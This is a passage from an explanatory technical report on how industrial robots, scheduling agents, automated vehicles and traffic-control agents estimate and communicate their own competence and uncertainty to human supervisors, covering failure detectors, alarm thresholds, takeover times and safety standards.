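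The European Union's Medical Device Regulation puts software in its highest risk class if the decisions it informs could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that advises on sepsis dosing would presumably fall in this class. Manufacturers must state the intended patients and users, the device's performance and its remaining risks. The AI Act's requirements on accuracy and human oversight will also apply from 2028.

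Like the AI Act, these rules mostly result in documents written in advance. For the AI Clinician, such a document could list that it was trained on records of adults in one Boston hospital, works in four-hour steps and does not use ultrasound results. It could not include facts about the current patient, for example that only four patients in the records were similar.

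## How can factory robots and scheduling agents make their limits known?

A robot that plugs memory cards into motherboards can repeat its task hundreds of times a day, and a camera can check every result within seconds, whereas a sepsis agent's designers learn only once per patient whether the treatment worked. Factories can therefore measure a robot's competence by counting how often it succeeds, at least under conditions they have already tried. Noticing when those conditions have changed is harder. The robot will keep working after a new batch of parts arrives or the lamps are changed, even though its earlier success rate may no longer apply.

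### Learning assembly from human corrections

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms directly on real parts with a system called HIL-SERL. An operator first steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of a finished task and 1,000 of an unfinished one. A classifier trained on these examples gives a positive reward only when the task is complete. The operator also demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. The robot then practises, and the operator takes over with a 3D mouse whenever it gets stuck or starts to go wrong.

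The software stores demonstrations and practice separately and learns equally from both. It adds corrections to both stores but the robot's own attempts only to the second, so the corrections carry extra weight. Because the robot learns from the reward, it can still find faster movements than the operator's. The main comparison method, HG-DAgger, received similar corrections but only imitated them:

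| Task | Training time | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, imitation and HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 and 4.8 |
| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% | 13.4 and 6.7 |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 and 8.8 |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 and 7.2 |

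The robot needed the corrections for some tasks. Without them, it inserted 48% of memory cards and never fitted the dashboard panel, even with 200 demonstrations instead of 20.

Each success rate comes from 100 trials, which is a lot for research but little for a production line. A robot with a 3% failure rate would complete 100 trials without a failure about 5% of the time. At 4.8 seconds per card, it could attempt 750 insertions an hour and would fail at about 22 of them. The robot also assembled a complete IKEA shelf in every trial, but this evidence is weaker because there were only ten trials and it was allowed two attempts at each stage.

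### What a record of interventions shows

Luo and colleagues also tracked how much help the robot needed:

Intervention rate = steps under human control / all steps in the attempt

The rate is the share of steps that the operator controls, so an operator who controls 12 of 48 steps has a rate of 25%. In the plotted tasks, the rate, averaged over 20 attempts at a time, fell to 0% by the end of training.

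This intervention rate depends on the operator's judgement as well as the robot's competence. A nervous operator will interrupt attempts that would have succeeded, and a tired one may let the robot fail. The researchers also deliberately made fewer corrections as the robot improved, which explains some of the fall in the rate. Because the operator's corrections contribute to successes during training, a plant needs to test the robot separately without them.

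The place and circumstances of each correction are more informative than the overall rate. If most takeovers happen in the last centimetre before the slot, or with one supplier's cards, the plant can test whether that condition limits the robot's competence. Luo and colleagues used the robot's own estimates of future reward to map the states where its actions matter most. In each state, they made 100 small random changes to the action and measured how much the estimate changed. Large changes mark states where a small error would spoil the attempt, much like the critical states that researchers have used to select clips. A supervisor of several robots could use such a map to decide when to watch each one, although the researchers used it only to explain the training.

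A rate of zero covers only the conditions that came up. The robot recovered when the researchers moved the motherboard during insertion and when they forced grippers open, but they present these as examples and give no success rate. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) points out that HIL-SERL and related methods do not explicitly address visual robustness.

When a person and a robot share a task, competence also depends on the person. In *Human-Robot Collaboration via Deep Reinforcement Learning of Real-World Interactions* (Tjomsland, Shafti and Faisal, 2019), a person and a learning agent each controlled one axis of a tray's tilt to roll a ball to a target. After about 30 minutes of joint training, five of ten participants did about as well with the agent as with a human expert. The other five did worse, and none of them had reached the target more than once early in training. A success rate measured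 with one operator may therefore not hold for another.

Operators' ratings of how well they work with a robot are no substitute for measuring the team's performance. In *Enhancing Team Performance with Transfer Learning During Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Learning*, Tsitos and Dagioglou (2022) halved the training time by letting the agent borrow actions from a policy trained with an expert. But in many cases, participants' ratings of the collaboration did not correlate with their team's measured performance.

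### Reading the signs of failure inside the policy

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually train them on demonstrations, sometimes with reinforcement learning afterwards. According to *SAFE* (2025), these models succeed at 80–90% of familiar tasks but only 30–60% of new ones, so a plant needs a way to detect failures. One model can attempt many tasks, so the plant cannot build a separate detector for each.

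The detector introduced in that paper uses the activity in the last layer of the robot's network. When the robot is failing, this activity tends to drift into the same region whatever the task. A small second network converts the activity into a failure score at every step and is trained using only labels for whether each run succeeded. In simulation, the better of two versions gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one 78% of the time on unseen tasks, compared with 74% for the best simpler method.

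That test used the highest score in the whole run, which may come after the robot has dropped the part. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their detector, VLA-TuG, only on what happens before a failure. They counted a failure as detected only if the alarm came no later than the failure itself, and they averaged the share of failures detected over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. On this measure, a perfect detector scores 100 and one that flags runs at random before they start scores 20.

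| Unseen tasks | VLA-TuG | Better version of SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| New task (simulation) | 40.2 | 42.3 |
| New combination of familiar elements (simulation) | 47.0 | 46.2 |
| New skill (simulation) | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Real robot | 25.8 | 25.1 |

VLA-TuG has a clear advantage only for new skills. On the real robot, both detectors were only slightly better than random flagging. The exact timing is also uncertain, because another AI model, Gemini, marked the moment of failure in each video.

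VLA-TuG also predicts which of ten kinds of failure, such as a missed grasp, is coming. A supervisor could use this prediction to choose between a retry and a stop. On unseen tasks with the real robot, however, VLA-TuG's top prediction was only 8% more accurate, in relative terms, than always naming the most common kind of failure.

Neither detector has a published lead time in seconds that a plant could use for planning. In the simulated tasks, the robot carries out each batch of movements in 0.4 seconds. An alarm one batch before a failure would leave enough time for software to pause the arm, but not for a person to take over.

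### Setting the alarm threshold

A score becomes an alarm when it crosses a threshold, and conformal prediction sets that threshold from past runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) provides a small example. The researchers recorded the highest failure score in each of 19 successful runs and accepted a false-alarm rate, α, of 5%. To find the threshold, sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position k:

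k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 19 runs, k is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. If a new successful run is like the old ones, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score. The new run therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a false alarm.

This 5% is an average over all possible sets of 19 recorded runs. If many plants calibrated their robots this way, about one in ten plants would have an actual false-alarm rate above 11%. The threshold also does not limit how many failures the detector misses, since a detector that never raised an alarm would still keep false alarms below 5%.

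The calculation assumes that old and new runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. New lamps or parts break this assumption. Suppose the highest of the 19 scores is 0.62, five of the 19 are above 0.47, and a new lamp adds 0.15 to every score. About a quarter of successful runs would then set off the alarm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) found a similar error in *RESCUE*. They set a detector modelled on SAFE for 5% false alarms, but it produced 26.5% on new tasks.

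Runs can also differ in length. SAFE and *FailureSpot* (2026) use a threshold that changes during a run to allow for normal variation in the score. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) keeps the threshold constant because some of its real tasks vary too much in length for step 50 of one run to be comparable with step 50 of another.

One remedy is to train and calibrate a failure detector on the variations expected in the plant. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) did this for a SAFE detector by adding runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions. On a real robot, this raised the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures detected, from 0.41 to 0.54 with one policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 with another, averaged over nine alarm settings. But more than half the runs failed, so an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73 with the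 first policy and 0.77 with the second, and only the second policy's detector did better than that.

Podolinsky and colleagues choose a threshold only if the calibration data show, with 90% confidence, that it meets both a limit on false alarms and a minimum for failures detected in time. Otherwise the software reports that it cannot meet the request, so a plant manager can learn this before installation rather than rely on a threshold that fails unnoticed. It did so in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated experiments, depending on the limits. When it gave a threshold, both limits held every time on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of cases, compared with at most 21% for the older conformal methods.

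The two limits also determine how many alarms must be real:

Share of real alarms ≥ πβ / [πβ + (1 − π)α]

The share of alarms that are real depends on how often the robot fails. If a detector catches at least 60% of failures and raises false alarms on at most 15% of successful runs, at least 63% of its alarms are real when the robot fails on 30% of runs. When the robot fails on 2% of runs, the guaranteed share is under 8%. A detector that works well on a research robot that fails often could therefore annoy workers with false alarms on a mature production line, where failures are rare.

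### When stopping the robot helps

A correct alarm is useless if nothing can be done about the failure. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted simulated runs from saved moments to see which failures could have been avoided. Among 66 failures of one policy, they found only 14 with a moment from which simply continuing would probably have succeeded. The number rose to 33 when the arm followed a scripted recovery, in which it froze, released the object if necessary and pulled back before trying again. The failures a robot can recover from therefore depend on the recovery routines engineers give it.

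They also calculated how many false alarms a plant could afford if every alarm led to a reset. For this policy, a reset cost as much as ten typical successful runs, and 13.7% of runs failed, or 0.159 failures for each success. Stopping a failure at the first step saved about 0.23 resets of wasted time. Stopping a good run cost about 1.24 resets, since the robot had to start again and might fail. The break-even rate is

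0.159 × 0.23 / 1.24 ≈ 3%

Even a detector that caught every failure would lose time overall if it also stopped more than about 3% of good runs. With the two stronger policies, none of the real detectors was shown to save time compared with never intervening. The SAFE-style detector did save time in one test, with a deliberately weakened policy that failed 34% of the time.

These results depend heavily on how much damage a failure does. In the simulations, every failed run ran out of time, and no parts broke. If each failure also destroyed a part worth five resets, a detector that caught every failure early could stop about 41% of good runs and still break even. Each plant should therefore work out its own break-even rate, much as a hospital would when deciding how often a robot may interrupt a nurse.

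The number of steps in a whole run predicted failure well for language-model agents, and here it did so perfectly because every failed run lasted the full 220 steps. One simple detector's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.64 when the researchers looked only at the early part of each run.

### Company claims about production lines

In November 2025 the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, whose chief scientist is Jianlan Luo of the HIL-SERL study, announced that it had deployed real-world reinforcement learning on a pilot line with the electronics manufacturer Longcheer. It claimed that robots there could learn new skills in tens of minutes. The same month, the American company Physical Intelligence reported that training with corrections and reinforcement had roughly halved its robots' failure rate on some of the hardest tasks, including assembling cardboard boxes for a factory that packs chocolates.

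Both companies were describing their own products, and there appears to be no independent count of failures per shift for either. The underlying methods have been tested independently in laboratories. *ReF-HIL* (2026), by a different team, adapted the public HIL-SERL code to the team's own UR5e arm, trained it on five real tasks and tested the final policies without human help. The team was also promoting a rival method, so it had no particular reason to get the best out of HIL-SERL. Before buying such a robot, a plant could ask for the number of cycles and human interventions, and the parts and lighting used, then repeat the count on its own line.

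### Agents that schedule work

A scheduling agent decides which order a free machine or vehicle should take next. In a job shop, where each order follows its own route between machines, planners have long used simple rules such as "earliest due date first". A learned policy can account for queues, due dates and machine states together, but planners cannot read it as they can a rule.

In 2022 Andreas Kuhnle and colleagues proposed using decision trees to make learned production control understandable. A tree might show that the agent favours urgent orders until the queue at the oven exceeds five. In a 2024 case study, Daniel Fischer and colleagues applied SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs, to a scheduling agent for a flow production line. They criticised such explanations for being hard to prove wrong and for ignoring what experts know. To address this, they wrote down beforehand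 what a sensible agent should pay attention to, then checked the explanations against that list.

Both approaches explain single choices, but a late order usually results from many choices over several hours. The planner also needs to know when the agent does worse than the old rule. Suppose simulations of a plant with two ovens give these results:

| Situation | Share of shifts | Late orders, agent | Late orders, due-date rule |
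|---|---|---|---|
| Both ovens running | 90% | 4 | 7 |
| One oven broken | 10% | 15 | 11 |
| Average | | 5.1 | 7.4 |

The agent does better than the rule on average, but switching to the rule whenever an oven breaks would reduce the average further, to 4.7. Unlike most agents, this one has a competent substitute that needs no human attention, so handing over has little downside. The plant can also simulate both from the current state of the shop before each shift. The comparison depends on the simulator, which may be wrong about a new machine or an unusual mix of orders.

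There appear to be no published trials in which working planners use such explanations to decide when to overrule an agent. The closest evidence is the trial in which 73 software engineers answered questions about a self-adapting web application. A test with planners could compare how many late orders result from their decisions with and without the explanations.

### Physical safety must not depend on confidence

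Task competence and physical safety need separate controls, because a robot that inserts every card correctly can still crush a worker's hand, and failed insertions don't necessarily endanger anyone. In the tray experiment, Tjomsland and colleagues set a fixed limit on rotation that applied whatever the agent chose. Luo and colleagues put force-related limits in the low-level controller so that the robot could try random movements safely during training.

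For industrial robots, the international standard ISO 10218, revised in 2025, sets out how to protect people who share a workspace with them. One method is to keep the robot far enough away that it can always stop before contact. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

Distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance + margin

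Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 0.5 metres per second. If the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop, moving 7.5 centimetres as it brakes, it must detect the person from about 0.77 metres away to stop before contact, or 0.97 metres with a 20-centimetre margin. A heavier part can lengthen the stopping distance, so new parts may require a new safety calculation as well as a new competence test.

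The other method allows contact but limits its force and pressure. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, whose content the 2025 revision absorbed, gives a limit of 140 newtons for a hand trapped against a surface. A learned detector with a 5% error rate may be good enough to prevent spoiled parts, but the plant must not rely on it to enforce these limits. The plant can slow the robot further when confidence is low, but must never let it exceed a limit, however high the confidence is.

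The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and adds requirements for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that work with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Manufacturers must provide for recording data on the decisions of software-based safety systems and keeping it for a year. If a safety function relies on self-evolving machine learning, an outside body must assess it. It is less clear how the rules apply to a policy that stops learning before delivery.

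Where relevant, such machines must also tell operators what they are going to do and why, in a way the operators can understand. This requirement is closer to live reporting than the AI Act's instructions for use are. But a robot arm could meet it by announcing that it will reach left for the next card, without mentioning that it has never handled cards from this supplier.

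## How can driving and traffic-control agents warn people in time?

A robot arm that detects a problem can stop until somebody comes to look, but a car on a motorway keeps moving while its driver puts down her phone and looks up. Even a correct warning is useless if it comes too late. The driver needs time to put her hands on the wheel and to work out where the other cars are, how fast they are moving and why the car warned her.

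### How far a car travels during a takeover

Takeover time is the time a driver needs to resume control after a warning. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found a mean of 2.7 seconds, though averages under different conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Understanding the traffic takes longer. In a 2017 experiment by Zhenji Lu and colleagues, people watched clips of traffic and then reconstructed the scene. Their memory of the cars' positions stopped improving with clips of about 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of the cars' speeds was still improving at 20 seconds. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

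| | Seconds | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average takeover | 2.7 | 45 m | 98 m |
| Learning where the other cars are | 7–12 | 117–200 m | 253–433 m |
| Steering steadily again | 35–40 | 583–667 m | 1,264–1,444 m |

Suppose a car travelling at 130 km/h detects a stationary vehicle 200 metres ahead and only warns its driver. She has 5.5 seconds before the car reaches it. If she takes over after 2.7 seconds, 102 metres are left and she has to brake at 6.4 m/s², which is possible on a dry road but may not be on a wet one. If she needs five seconds, 19 metres are left and she will crash. The car therefore has to start braking by itself.

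Designers can have vehicles warn drivers earlier about hazards that appear on a map or in a forecast. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) concludes that a warning time that adapts to the driver suits drivers better than a fixed one. It recommends predicting the driver's takeover time and adding a buffer, since the takeover time is only the minimum warning the driver needs.

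### A truck that rejects unfamiliar actions

An agent can gain time by acting on its own uncertainty before a person responds. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, trained a simulated truck to do this on a three-lane, one-way motorway. Ten neural networks estimated the future reward of each action, such as braking or changing lanes.

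To make the networks less likely to agree on a wrong prediction in an unfamiliar situation, the researchers paired each one with a second network that has random settings and never learns:

Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + βpₖ(s, a)

Here f is the part that learns, p is the random part, and β sets the weight of p. Suppose the random parts add 3 to one network's estimate and subtract 3 from another's. The learning parts learn to cancel these errors in familiar traffic, so the two estimates agree. But they have not learned the correction for a situation unlike any in training, so the estimates tend to differ there.

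The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the ten estimates divided by their mean. This ratio was about 0.01 in ordinary traffic, so they set the limit at 0.02. The software rejects every action above the limit and chooses the best of those that remain. If none remain, the truck brakes at 4 m/s².

They then tried situations that had never occurred in training. In one, a vehicle had stopped in the truck's lane, and slower cars blocked the next lane. A standard agent with a single network braked too late and hit the vehicle. The ten networks also favoured keeping the same speed at first, which would have led to a crash. But their disagreement exceeded the limit as soon as the vehicle came within the truck's 200-metre sensor range, and the truck stopped in time. At 25 metres per second, the truck needed 78 metres to stop, so it had to start braking within 4.9 seconds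 of detecting the vehicle. That would have been long enough for an average driver to respond to a warning, but not for one who first needed seven seconds to understand the traffic.

In another test, a car came up from behind in the next lane at 55 metres per second, almost 200 km/h. The standard agent pulled out in front of it and caused a collision. The truck with ten networks rejected the lane change but accepted gentle braking in its own lane, so it waited for the car to pass and then overtook. It did not need an emergency stop or a driver. With oncoming traffic, disagreement among the networks was at least ten times the limit.

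These demonstrations cover individual situations and don't give a failure rate. The measure is also unreliable when the average estimate is close to zero, because dividing by the mean then produces a huge value even if the networks almost agree.

Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, tested the same method on a car that has to cross other traffic. The uncertainty limit prevented all collisions in ordinary test runs, and most collisions when other cars drove at up to 20 metres per second, compared with 8 to 12 in training. In one ordinary run, uncertainty rose early enough before a collision for braking to prevent it. However, the fallback could brake at up to 10 m/s², twice the normal maximum, so stronger braking may account for some of the improvement.

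### Adding the risk from chance

A truck can also be in danger in a completely familiar situation, such as an intersection where buildings hide the crossing traffic. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, therefore had each of the ten networks predict the whole range of possible rewards as well as the average. The truck follows its policy only if the chosen action passes two tests:

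Chance: variance of the possible rewards, averaged over the networks < σₐ²

Inexperience: variance of the ten networks' average estimates < σₑ²

Otherwise, the truck stops before the intersection if it still can. If it can't, it carries out the chosen action anyway, because stopping in the middle could cause more collisions. At 15 metres per second, with braking limited to 3 m/s², the truck needs 37.5 metres to stop. If the agent becomes uncertain closer to the stop line than that, the truck can't stop in time, just as a driver can't when warned too late.

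The limit on chance roughly corresponds to a limit on collision risk. The truck receives 10 points for crossing and −10 for a collision. If these were the only outcomes and discounting made no difference, a collision probability of p would give a variance of 400p(1 − p). A limit of σₐ = 2, which is a variance of 4, would then allow a risk of about 1%, and σₐ = 1 would allow about 0.25%. In one example, a car had slowed down behind another that was turning, and the agent expected the slowing car to turn as well. The variance for driving on was 12, equivalent to a risk of about 3%, so either limit would have made the truck wait.

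In light traffic, the agent trained without risk aversion crossed in an average of 15.8 seconds and collided in 10.8% of runs. Its predictions included the possibility of a collision, but the rewards made the risk worth taking. With a discount factor of 0.95 per second, crossing at that speed was worth about 3.5 points on average, while a cautious crossing in 24 seconds was worth about 2.9. Training the agent to maximise the average of the worst half of its results instead cut collisions to 0.1% and raised the average time to 24 seconds. An agent that estimates risk accurately can therefore still be unsafe if its rewards favour taking the risk.

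In dense traffic, the researchers tested the fallback on 1,000 runs for each trained agent and averaged the results over five agents:

| Agent | Collisions | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent with one network | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Ten networks, no fallback | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Fallback for chance, σₐ = 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Fallback for chance, σₐ = 1.0 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| Fallback for chance and inexperience, σₐ = 1.5 and σₑ = 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

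Adding the test for inexperience removed the remaining collisions and added only 1.7 seconds per crossing, whereas removing them with a stricter limit on chance added almost 24 seconds. Even traffic like that in training evidently contained rare situations the agent had not mastered. But no collisions in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, a truck that crossed 100 such intersections a day would have a collision every three or four days on average. The simulation was harsher than a real road in that the other cars never braked for the truck, but easier in that the truck received exact positions and speeds for every vehicle it could see.

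Hoel and colleagues also raised the other cars' top speed from the 15 metres per second used in training to 25. Without a fallback, collisions increased sharply. A strict enough limit on inexperience prevented the increase, but more runs timed out with the truck still waiting. At a real intersection, someone would then have to help the truck, but the experiments did not include such a person.

### Showing the driver a confidence level

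A driver might be better prepared if she could see the agent's confidence fall before it needs her. In their motorway study, Hoel and colleagues suggest a continuous score that could supply such a display, although they intended it for other safety software:

Confidence = 1 − (disagreement − usual minimum) / (limit − usual minimum)

If the usual minimum disagreement is 0.01 and the limit is 0.02, the truck's gentle braking, with a disagreement of about 0.015, would score 0.5. Changing lanes in front of the fast car, with a disagreement of 0.025, would score −0.5. These scores are not probabilities of success, so showing them on a graded bar would be less misleading than showing them as percentages.

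Three studies tested displays of this kind in driving simulators, but none used an agent trained by reinforcement learning. In 2013, Tove Helldin and colleagues had 59 people ride in an automated car through snow. Those who could see how well the car could drive itself took control faster when necessary, even though they spent less time looking at the road. They also trusted the car less. The same year, Johannes Beller and colleagues showed drivers a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, those drivers had a longer time to collision, and so a larger safety margin. They were also more aware of the situation and, unlike Helldin's participants, trusted the car more.

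The opposite effects on trust don't necessarily conflict. A warning can lower trust in a car that has trouble driving in snow and raise trust in one that reports its problems accurately. Takeover performance is a better measure than trust, and it improved in both studies.

In 2019, Alexander Kunze and colleagues used a stylised heartbeat and a number to show changing uncertainty. Drivers took over more safely and adjusted how often they looked at the road. But the display significantly increased their workload and interfered with the visual task they were doing in the meantime. This is a serious drawback because people use automated driving partly to do other things.

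A continuous display also helps only if confidence falls gradually. In thickening snow, a driver may have minutes to prepare. In the stopped-vehicle case, the truck's disagreement rose only when the vehicle came within sensor range, so a display would have given no more notice than an alarm. Summaries shown before a trip, such as the clips of critical driving situations, cannot warn the driver about a vehicle stopped ahead that day.

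### Declared limits and estimated limits

Regulators and manufacturers also rely on an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself. It can specify road types, speeds and weather. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, approved in Germany in 2021, originally worked only in heavy traffic on suitable stretches of motorway at up to 60 km/h. A sensor in its wheel well detects wet roads, which is the kind of information the hospital robot needed.

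UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the United Nations body that sets vehicle rules, covers cars that keep to a lane and control their own speed. When such a car is about to leave the domain it was designed for, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. Under the regulation, the car must suspend any built-in display the driver is using for something else as soon as the demand appears. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), the current series of amendments raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes.

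The demand must come early enough for the car to stop before a foreseeable event, such as the end of the motorway, if the driver doesn't respond. For an unexpected event, it must come as soon as the system detects the problem. If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, a controlled stop with braking of no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 while stopping, a total of 524 metres, which is far beyond the range of a 200-metre sensor. A map can give that much notice of a motorway exit, but a car that suddenly encounters an obstacle needs emergency braking, which the regulation covers separately.

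The next table compares declared limits with the uncertainty estimates from the motorway experiment:

| Situation | Check against declared limits | Agent's estimated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The motorway ends in 3 km | Can give 83 seconds' notice at 130 km/h | Has no reason to rise yet |
| A vehicle has stopped on a dry motorway | No demand, if the road and weather are within limits | Rises 200 m before the vehicle |
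| A very fast car approaches from behind | No demand, for the same reason | Rules out a lane change |
| There is ice on the road | Demand, if a sensor detects the ice | Doesn't respond to the ice itself |

The last estimate fails because the truck observed only the positions and speeds of vehicles, so ice could affect its uncertainty only by changing how those vehicles moved. Authorities can check declared limits before a vehicle goes on sale, but no list of limits covers every stopped vehicle or reckless driver. An agent's uncertainty estimate can cover some of these cases if the agent observes the relevant feature. An outcome assessment could add a forecast for the whole trip, but it would depend on the same observations.

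### Cars without a driver to warn

Outsiders can't easily tell how much reinforcement learning contributes to vehicles on the road in 2026, or whether their software estimates its uncertainty as Hoel's truck does, because companies publish little about either. In 2018, Alex Kendall and colleagues at the British company Wayve used reinforcement learning to teach a real car to follow a lane, with a safety driver who intervened when necessary. Since then, the more common approach has been to train software to imitate human driving and use reinforcement learning, if at all, to improve it in simulation. In 2022, Yiren Lu and colleagues at Waymo, the American robotaxi company, reported that in simulations based on recorded driving, this combination reduced safety failures in the most difficult scenarios by 38% compared with imitation alone.

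A robotaxi has no driver to warn, so it sends requests for help to remote staff. Waymo's cars send a question with views of the scene, and a staff member answers it or suggests a path. The software remains in control of the car and can reject the suggestion. This avoids a person taking over at speed, but the car still has to wait safely for an answer.

How long a car waits for help depends on how many other cars need it. In 2023, Waymo's competitor Cruise said that its cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time, often because they requested it before it was clear they needed it. If one person looked after 20 cars and each independently needed help 3% of the time, two or more would need help at once about 12% of the time.

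Cars in the same city can run into difficulty at the same time, though. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark intersection as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The company said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. But so many requests arrived at once that some answers were late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Each request may have been sensible on its own, so a limit for each car would not prevent such a surge. An attention budget like the one in the power-grid competition would have to cover the whole fleet.

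### Minutes to decide in rail and air traffic control

Rail and air traffic controllers often have minutes rather than seconds to decide, but each decision can affect many vehicles. The European project AI4REALNET is developing agents to assist these controllers and electricity grid operators. The project runs from October 2023 to March 2027, according to its *AI for Real-World Network Operation*.

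Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, describe the time limit that such agents have to respect:

Last Time To Decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect

When a power line is overloaded, operators have to relieve it before heat makes it expand so far that it disconnects automatically. Train dispatchers face similar deadlines. Suppose a train travelling at 120 km/h is 10 km from a junction, and the track beyond the junction is blocked. The train will reach the junction in five minutes. If a diversion has to be set up one minute before that, the dispatcher has four minutes to decide. If she needs two minutes to check a proposal, she must receive it within the next two minutes. She will probably need longer to check proposals when the agent's confidence is low, so the least certain proposals should arrive earliest.

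For railways, the project uses the simulator Flatland. Schneider (2025), in *The FLATLAND Framework*, describes trains as agents that travel to their stations across a grid of track cells. Each train can observe its surroundings, the possible routes ahead or the entire network. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026) uses the same simulator, with one learned policy for dispatching trains and another for choosing their routes. It runs the combined agent with 50 random seeds. The simulated trains keep a constant speed, which leaves out much of the difficulty of mixing express and freight traffic.

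*BlueSky-Gym* (Groot, Leto and colleagues, 2024) turns the air traffic simulator BlueSky into seven practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Four common algorithms trained stably on all seven, but none was best on every task. A supervisor comparing agents would therefore need results for her own task.

The project's main air traffic problem is how to divide airspace into sectors. Supervisors split a busy sector between controllers or merge quiet ones. According to Mussi and colleagues, they have no integrated tool for this. The planned agent would monitor traffic, predict when the sectors need to change, and either recommend a plan or carry it out. On the railways, an assistant could propose new schedules or check a dispatcher's plan. In a more automated version, the agent would reschedule trains by itself while supervisors adjusted settings such as the acceptable delay.

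*AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a project report in the European Commission's CORDIS database, covers progress up to September 2025. The team has built a shared screen that shows operators the agent's recommendations alongside the current situation and measures such as robustness. It has also developed "what-if" displays and methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty, including conformal prediction. For testing, it has defined 12 scenarios and 62 measures, and written software that simulates failures and cyberattacks. These measures include operators' trust and workload, but the report contains no results from trials with dispatchers or controllers, so it provides no evidence yet that the displays help people decide in time.

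*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) examines why an agent recommends particular actions to keep aircraft out of a no-fly zone. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) applies a regulated assessment framework like those used for human trainees. An agent that passed would have met a standard that controllers already understand. But a controller with two aircraft on converging paths would still need to know whether the agent has a solution and how long she can wait for it before acting herself.
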